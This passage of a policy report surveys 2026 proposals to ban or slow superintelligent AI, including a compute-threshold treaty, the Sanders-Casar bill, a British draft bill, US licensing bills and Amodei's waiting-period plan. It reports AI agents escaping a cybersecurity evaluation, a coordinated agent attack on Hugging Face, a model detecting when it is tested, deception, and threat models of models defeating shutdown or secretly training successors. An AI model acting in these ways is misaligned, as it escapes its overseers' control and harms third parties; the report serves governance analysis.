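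The treaty's main rule would prohibit any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. Developers would need approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to let the coalition monitor it, while smaller runs would remain unrestricted. The ceiling is a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Two models that anyone could download in 2025 were already above it. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, since the ceiling applies only to new training. The team set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and it thinks setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. The parties could change both figures during negotiations or afterwards.

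To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. By a rough calculation, 16 of them working at half that speed would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but it could break the prohibition only if its owners were very patient or had far more chips.

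The coalition's intelligence services and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips. The coalition would then try to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to distinguish running an existing model from training a new one.

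A limit on compute would not stop progress by itself, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards ASI or that would make the agreement harder to verify. A discovery that let developers train a frontier model on a few chips could do both. Inspectors can't monitor research by counting it, as they can with chips, and the coalition would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrow, but the treaty would still outlaw some scientific work.

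States that refused to take part would face export controls on chips and the materials and machines for making them, then sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt a project that was heading towards ASI. The team doesn't expect states to accept all this at once, and it proposes building up to the full agreement in stages.

The halt would end when developers could build ASI without catastrophic risk, which would require researchers to solve the critical problems in alignment first. That could take decades. Because the United States and China would dominate the council, they would largely decide when that condition was met. The treaty would also have to survive changes of government, wars and trade disputes. If its chance of collapse were only 2% a year, another invented figure, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. The treaty would also make part of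 the alignment research harder, because researchers could study existing models but could not train stronger ones to see how new problems arise.

The team concedes that a halt would have several drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information. The agreement would also create some routes to authoritarian rule, though the team thinks the present course creates more. But it argues that a halt would also help with other dangers, including mass unemployment, misuse of powerful AI and instability between states, so people who doubt the takeover scenario might still support it.

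### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates its introduction to 3 September, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on 23 September that it did not yet have a number.

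The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence between 3 and 23 September, which explains why press reports disagree about it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Sanders's press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, whether or not it meets the performance threshold.

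Under this bill, nobody could develop or deploy such a system. Because the ban covers development, it would apply earlier than most of the duties now in force, and a company couldn't avoid it by keeping its model for internal use. The ban would also be permanent unless Congress passed a new law to lift it, even if researchers had solved alignment. MIRI's treaty and the Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, both describe conditions under which a prohibition could end.

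The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI systems. Licensing would then require companies to submit plans to the department before developing a system and to obtain its final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to defeat shutdown commands.

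The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. This makes sense if the system meets the legal definition but is still under control. A system capable of disempowering humanity might resist, so the ban has to work mainly by deterring people from building one. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty," which, according to MeriTalk, means it would have to dissolve and permanently cease business.

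Roll Call describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The provision is meant to apply before anyone reaches superintelligence, and it could be the most important part of the bill.

The bill would have the United States seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, coordinate with allies, and use export controls against projects in other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Several current employees of AI companies have still endorsed the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety worker Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly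 and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also wants a deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

### The British bill

In the United Kingdom, the campaign group ControlAI has written a bill that would make developing superintelligence a crime. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to draft it. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced it as a private member's bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

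ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not rely on a comparison with human thinking. It is close to the idea of dominance as control, since it concerns whether an AI system could overrule human institutions.

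The draft also regulates three kinds of precursor:

- *Resources* are measurable inputs to development. The home secretary would have to include computing capacity and could require major providers to keep a register of their customers and what they use it for.
- *Skills* are capabilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists hacking, manipulating people, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction.
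- *Accelerants* are technical goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, AI research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves.

Anyone who intentionally worked towards superintelligence, or recklessly disregarded the risk of developing it, would commit an offence. Hoping to benefit humanity or following a voluntary safety code would be no defence. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine for as long as the offence continued. The court would normally order the destruction of the model's weights and code. Pursuing automated AI research would carry the same penalties.

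The rule on automated research directly targets recursive self-improvement, but it applies only if people have not specified or approved the aims, designs or methods before each important stage. A company might avoid the rule by having an employee approve each stage without properly examining it. Under the draft's definition of precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count. The draft has no such wording for automated research, where it would matter more.

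The draft would give the home secretary powers that no authority in Europe or America now has over a model in development. Inspectors could enter a laboratory and test its systems. The home secretary could order a company to suspend an activity that was likely to break the law. If a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, the home secretary could also issue an emergency direction, even to a company that had broken no rule, which could last six months and be renewed. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and reduce the liability of people who report accidents or other people's offences. This might help with a problem the EU had in 2026, when it learned of some escapes from the press.

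The offences would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the UK, so the ban would not cover a model trained entirely abroad, even if it endangered people in the UK. The draft tries to address this by requiring the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The government would also have to plan how the army, the police and other services would respond if someone developed a superintelligence anyway, and rehearse those plans twice a year.

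Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. Private members' bills without government support usually fail, though legislators often use them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). On 8 September, Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. A minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He pointed to the AI Security Institute, which gathers evidence on the risks, rather than to a ban.

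### What would count as superintelligence

A developer would need to know that a system was illegal before building it, since a conviction afterwards might come too late. The definition of 3 September, which covered systems that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, would have failed this test almost immediately. If Brockman was right that Astra might qualify as AGI, OpenAI may have released a system that met the ban's definition of superintelligence on the day Sanders and Casar announced it.

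The revised wording, under which a system must exceed human performance in most domains, could more easily cover existing models, depending on which humans are used for comparison. A typical adult can't write a computer program, prove a theorem or translate a contract into Japanese. Several models released in 2026 might well outperform that person in most fields of written knowledge, but they would have a much weaker claim to outperform the best specialist in each field. The result also depends on which domains are counted, since models would do better on a list of university subjects than on one that included running a restaurant for a year or settling a family quarrel. A court could rule either way on existing models unless the law or the new department settled both points first.

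A stricter legal definition creates a different problem, because it would leave out systems capable of displacing humans. Scher and colleagues describe ASI as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. No present model meets that description. A system that could hack a country's power grid, outwit its generals and control its banks would also fail to meet it if the system were not substantially better than humans at writing poetry. The treaty avoids this problem because its prohibition on training depends on compute, which a developer can calculate in advance, but it also forbids many harmless models.

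Defining superintelligence by its power over humans comes closer to the danger. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes another British proposal, supported by Sobel, under which a system would count as superintelligent only if it could autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill combines the two approaches. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's evaluation programme would look for systems that work alone for long periods, match or exceed humans in most domains, and might modify themselves to get around human control.

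No one can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, though. Evaluators can measure how well it hacks, persuades or plans, but someone must then judge whether those abilities would be enough. The British definition might also include systems that few people would call superintelligent, such as a swarm of military drones that could adapt to its surroundings and defeat the British army but do nothing else. The draft binds the state as well as private companies, so it might apply to the armed forces' own weapons.

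The rules on precursors would cause problems for existing models. Models already deceive people, as Scher and colleagues point out, so a literal reading of the American ban on systems with the capacity to deceive could cover products now on sale. Under the British draft, developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in a model's ability to hack on its own. Finding flaws in software depends largely on understanding code, so a better programming model will usually be better at hacking. The draft would require developers to manage skills that carry over in this way, and a company that took the duty seriously might be unable to release a substantially better programming model in Britain. Supporters of a halt may welcome that result, but legislators should understand before voting for the bill that it would restrict far more than machines that could overthrow the government.

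In the United States, the new department and its expert board would apply these definitions, as would the courts that tried offenders. In Britain, the home secretary could suspend a project on a reasonable belief that the law had been or would be broken and that the project risked contributing to superintelligence. A criminal conviction would require more than reasonable belief. To make recklessness easier to prove, the draft presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence wherever someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. It also lets inspectors run their evaluations without the company observing, so that developers can't train a model to pass a test they have already seen.

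## The case for licensing and slowing AI development without a ban

A legislature that bans superintelligence has to define it before anyone has built it. If the legislature licenses or slows AI development instead, it can leave more of that judgement to officials who examine each new model. Many people who prefer this approach share the fears of those who want a ban, but they think developers could make the danger small if they had enough time, and that stopping development entirely would either fail or sacrifice too much.

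### The argument for pacing

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people develop it. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing internally, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

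Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. The other two reasons depend heavily on that belief, because if nobody can control such a system, its benefits may never arrive and it matters much less which country builds it first.

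Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53, because it was unclear what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have targeted the wrong ones. By June of that year Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block any model that failed. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

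In September, Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that testing was not enough and that companies had to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

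Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. Models were then too weak to deceive people or hack into systems, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do both, which gives researchers something to study. He believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on how quickly that research can make models safer, which he does not estimate.

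More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already asked for something similar in late July 2026, when they signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a request for the ability to slow down, so people could sign it without agreeing on when, or whether, to use that ability.

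Supporters want a law because a company that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security around Astra. Astra's testers then told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025 OpenAI had already stated in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law that bound every American developer would remove that excuse, at least for American competitors.

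*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of AI development, going faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional slowdown. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers. This plan avoids slowing development before the danger appears, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed. Leicht supports developing such mechanisms but still thinks the main problem with pacing is that no one knows what it means in practice.

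### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, there were three bills in Congress that would give the government power to block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on who tests a model and what happens if nobody makes a decision.

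The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before its release or internal use. Each model would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

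Requiring tests before internal use would cover AI research that a company does with an unreleased model. The EU has no express power to stop such research. Evaluators would still need somewhere safe to run the tests, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

SAFE is also the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. These might limit how much a model's test scores could rise in six months, for example, or how much compute could be used for the next model. In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, the companies have to specify the bounds, so the provision's effect would depend heavily on whether CAISI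 could reject loose ones.

CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The British draft bill makes such research a crime, while SAFE would leave the decision to the agency. CAISI could then tighten the requirement as models improved, or relax it under pressure. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost immediately.

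Finally, SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI without proving that anyone intended the attack. Having to pay for small and medium-sized accidents would give developers a reason to prevent them. Liability would do much less to prevent displacement. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that would cost a hundred times its value deters it no more than one that would just bankrupt it. Nobody could enforce a judgment if AI systems had taken control.

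Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. The model would stay off the market until officials approved it, whereas if they had only a power to block, it would go on sale unless they acted in time. An overworked agency would therefore delay models instead of letting them through. However, a developer that needs approval only for release could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

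Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the third bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four cosponsors (*Congress moves at tech pace*). They took it from a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would very broadly preempt, or set aside, state laws on the same matter. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act to preserve stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

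FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent organisations to assess models. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argued for it in comments carried by Capitol Releases on the original FRONTIER Act. He said AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should not try to write perfect rules and freeze them. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, competition may favour lenient ones, much as credit-rating agencies had reasons to be generous to the banks that paid them before 2008.

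The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a blueprint for testing AI models before release. The paper argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government testing team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that a testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The revised FRONTIER Act also lacks binding federal safety standards. Verifiers could report that a model was dangerous, and officials could then block it, but the law would not specify how safe a model must be.

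### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines what he thinks federal legislation should contain:

- *Risk assessments.* Developers assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
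- *Embedded evaluators.* Independent experts work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- *A speed limit.* A new frontier model may not help to improve its successors until a waiting period has passed.
- *Safety thresholds.* Developers must meet them before they advance their models further.

The government could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In June he had asked only for a power over deployment. The embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows the procedures it describes, which an official who only reads its reports can't do. They have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators and OpenAI followed, but Zvi says neither company has given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

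Between the second and third essays, Anthropic had shown lawmakers a much less popular text, a discussion draft of a federal bill. *Politico* published the leaked draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. He argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it already was to keep a dangerous model off the market, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. He thought Anthropic's business interests seemed to have outweighed its concern for safety.

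The November proposals go further on the points Hashim raised. Besides the power to block, Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed in most areas. He also wants to keep tort liability, the ordinary right to sue over harm. Unlike the sponsor of California's SB 813, he would not let a company escape that liability by showing it had complied with the AI law.

The bill Anthropic lobbies for in the next Congress will be better evidence of what it wants than an essay, because an essay commits a company to less. In June, four months before the leak, Amodei had asked for a power to block models, so Anthropic's public position and the text it gave lawmakers had already differed once.

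### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's speed limit is meant to stop recursive self-improvement from proceeding without human involvement. It would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones to improve future frontier models. Researchers would study the new model during the wait, which an agency could later lengthen substantially. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

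Suppose that a company needs three months to build each generation, and that each model is built entirely with the help of the one before. Without a wait, it completes four generations a year. With a 90-day wait, each cycle takes about six months, and it completes two. The effect grows as AI speeds up the work:

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
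| Three months | 4 a year | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| One month | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Two weeks | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The strongest argument for a 90-day wait is that it would limit developers to about four generations of AI systems a year, however fast they could build them. Companies would lose relatively little while progress was slow, and the rule would automatically become more restrictive if AI research accelerated.

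The wait does not limit how much better each generation may be. If every new model multiplied the speed of AI research by 1.5, four generations in a year would multiply it by about five, and two would multiply it by 2.25. But a company that released only two models a year could still reach the fivefold increase if each model multiplied the speed by 2.25. It would have a reason to try, by using more compute or saving up improvements. Larger jumps could make development more dangerous, because testers would see fewer intermediate models and get fewer warnings from failures they could still correct.

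The example also exaggerates the slowdown, because a company's human researchers and older models could keep working during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. They also assume, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might try to avoid the rule with a series of modest updates.

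Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, if the company kept it up throughout. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A measure can therefore set a company back considerably in commercial terms while barely slowing AI development.

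### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August, the AI Futures Project, the research group Lifland belongs to, proposed four ways for the United States to slow its own developers. It recommends starting with the simplest and moving to the more demanding ones as the government learns to run them. It would use the second or the third, but not both.

The first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running finished models for users. Customers would keep the products they have. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until other rules are ready.

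The second option sets minimum shares of compute. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for private work on better models. Auditors would check these shares, but they would not have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, which is often hard. Instead, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so competitors could read any capabilities research it did there. The government would measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares if models still improved too fast.

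In November, two members of the group developed this option further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Under their proposal, companies would first have to disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor verify it. The government would then cap the share used for capabilities research. In their illustrative example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to this research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to arrange something more durable.

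The third option would allow companies to use only older models in AI research. The group's best guess is that a model should have finished training at least nine months earlier, which is at least three times as long as Amodei's waiting period. The rule would slow the research and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage it or secretly train its successor to share its aims. The delay would help most against a model that already had such aims and had hidden them from its testers.

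The fourth option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's activities, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example is that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Existential risk is the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. A company with strong evidence of safety could move quickly, and companies would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. The group considers this system ideal in principle but the hardest to run well.

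A cap of 1% a month on the risk of catastrophe is less strict than it sounds. If the months are independent, it would permit a risk of about 11% a year and 45% over five years. If it applied to each company separately and five companies each used their full allowance, the risk would reach about 45% in a single year. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and whether it looks reckless depends on the alternative. The 11% permitted in a year is about the minimum risk that Hubinger expects over a decade, but only a third of the yearly risk implied by Williams's estimate for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

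### Limits based on perplexity

Hashim and colleagues report that by early December two of OpenAI's leaders, chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage it has not seen before and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice models work with pieces of words.) If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

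perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gave the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and one that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. A law could set a minimum perplexity or limit how much developers may lower it each year.

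Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would also reflect improvements in prediction that come from better algorithms. Perplexity is also a continuous measure, while many tests of AI become useless once models solve every question.

But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it can act. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on tasks such as programming, which can make it far better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. The score also depends on which passages a tester chooses and how the model divides words into pieces, so a regulator would have to standardise both and keep the passages secret. Finally, perplexity describes one model at a time, so it does not measure the part of the danger in the Hugging Face attack that came from hundreds of agents working together.

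### Whether slowing down is enough

Supporters of a ban object that slowing development would only delay uncontrollable AI. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Representative Casar wrote after Amodei's November essay appeared, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Sanders would prohibit such systems permanently, whereas Amodei would let companies build them once they met the safety thresholds.

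Licensing may be closer to a ban in practice than it looks, since safety thresholds that no developer could meet would amount to a ban. Supporters of the two policies disagree about how much proof of safety they would accept and how long they expect researchers to need to find it.

Amodei hopes that a year or two would make a large difference. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one, then resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days gains two to five months. The proposed initial wait would therefore fall well short of even the year or two Amodei hopes for, so the agency would have to lengthen it or rely mostly on the safety thresholds.

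Those thresholds have their own problems. A common version relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt until it answers their objections. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Blocking dangerous models also doesn't stop thieves from stealing a company's research methods and using them elsewhere.

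Westover's other, more serious objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and he expects them to give in. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. So he and his colleagues prefer simple limits on compute for now. These do not require anyone to prove that a model is safe, but they also slow harmless research.

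Zvi has similar doubts about risk assessments and tests. He supports both, but he can't see how to write a reporting requirement that Meta, xAI or even Anthropic couldn't satisfy with paperwork alone if it wanted to. Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. The tests have also become less reliable. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could detect about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

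A law could answer part of this objection by attaching consequences to bad results. In September, more than a dozen organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked the Senate's leaders for safety standards set and enforced by the government, and for compulsory independent audits. SAFE would provide the standards, and a company that met its reporting duties on paper could still have its model blocked. But blocking models helps only if officials know which ones are dangerous. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, stricter penalties for its developer won't reveal the problem.

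### Whether the rules would favour incumbents

Other critics suspect that companies such as Anthropic want rules because the rules would protect them. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that only the largest developers can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the incumbents would write the rules and then "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already doubted in June that Anthropic's suggestion of a global slowdown was sincere. He told Scientific American that he thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead."

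Amodei's motives matter when Anthropic drafts a bill, but a rule's effect on competition does not depend on them. Most of these proposals apply only to frontier developers, so a small company that builds video software would bear no direct cost. A company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for lawyers and audits, but these would cost little compared with the chips. Licensing is a greater danger to competition, because a newcomer would need permission from officials who had worked with the established firms for years and might have learned from them what a safe model looks like.

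A waiting period that applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities mainly slows the leader and gives competitors time to catch up. A cap on the share of compute that companies can use for research, however, tends to preserve their relative positions. Under a 15% cap, a company with ten times as many chips as a rival could still use ten times as many to improve its models.

In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He complained that Anthropic did the opposite by using its top model for its own research and saying it would hinder others who tried to do the same. Competitors could use the best model to build a better one, so Howard is wrong that the frontier could not, by definition, advance under his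 rule. The rule would spread power among more companies, which was his main concern. He does not think anyone should try to slow self-improvement.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. A government could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Amodei partly addressed this. In June he wanted to limit the power to four risks, with protection against political favouritism, and in November he asked for a well-defined administrative process. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because people know so little about how to measure these risks.

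The AI Futures Project's options differ most in how much discretion they give officials. To enforce a minimum share of compute, officials have to count chips and check what the chips are used for, which leaves fairly little room for favouritism, whereas a cap on existential risk requires them to decide whose estimate of the risk to believe. The group prefers the risk cap but admits that this discretion makes it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

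## The case against restricting development

People oppose restricting AI development for different reasons. Some do not believe that AI could displace humans in the foreseeable future. Others accept that it might, but think that preventing it would sacrifice more lives or freedom than it saved. A few would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Two scholars argue that giving AI systems legal rights could protect humans. Some of these views conflict. For example, if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, it will not abolish ageing in time to save most people now alive, which weakens the argument that restrictions would sacrifice lives.

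### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known argument that AI will not displace humans as the dominant species, which would leave legislation with no displacement to prevent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies without taking control of them. They criticise both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". If they are right, Russell's gorilla problem does not arise, because AI is not a second species that could rule over humans.

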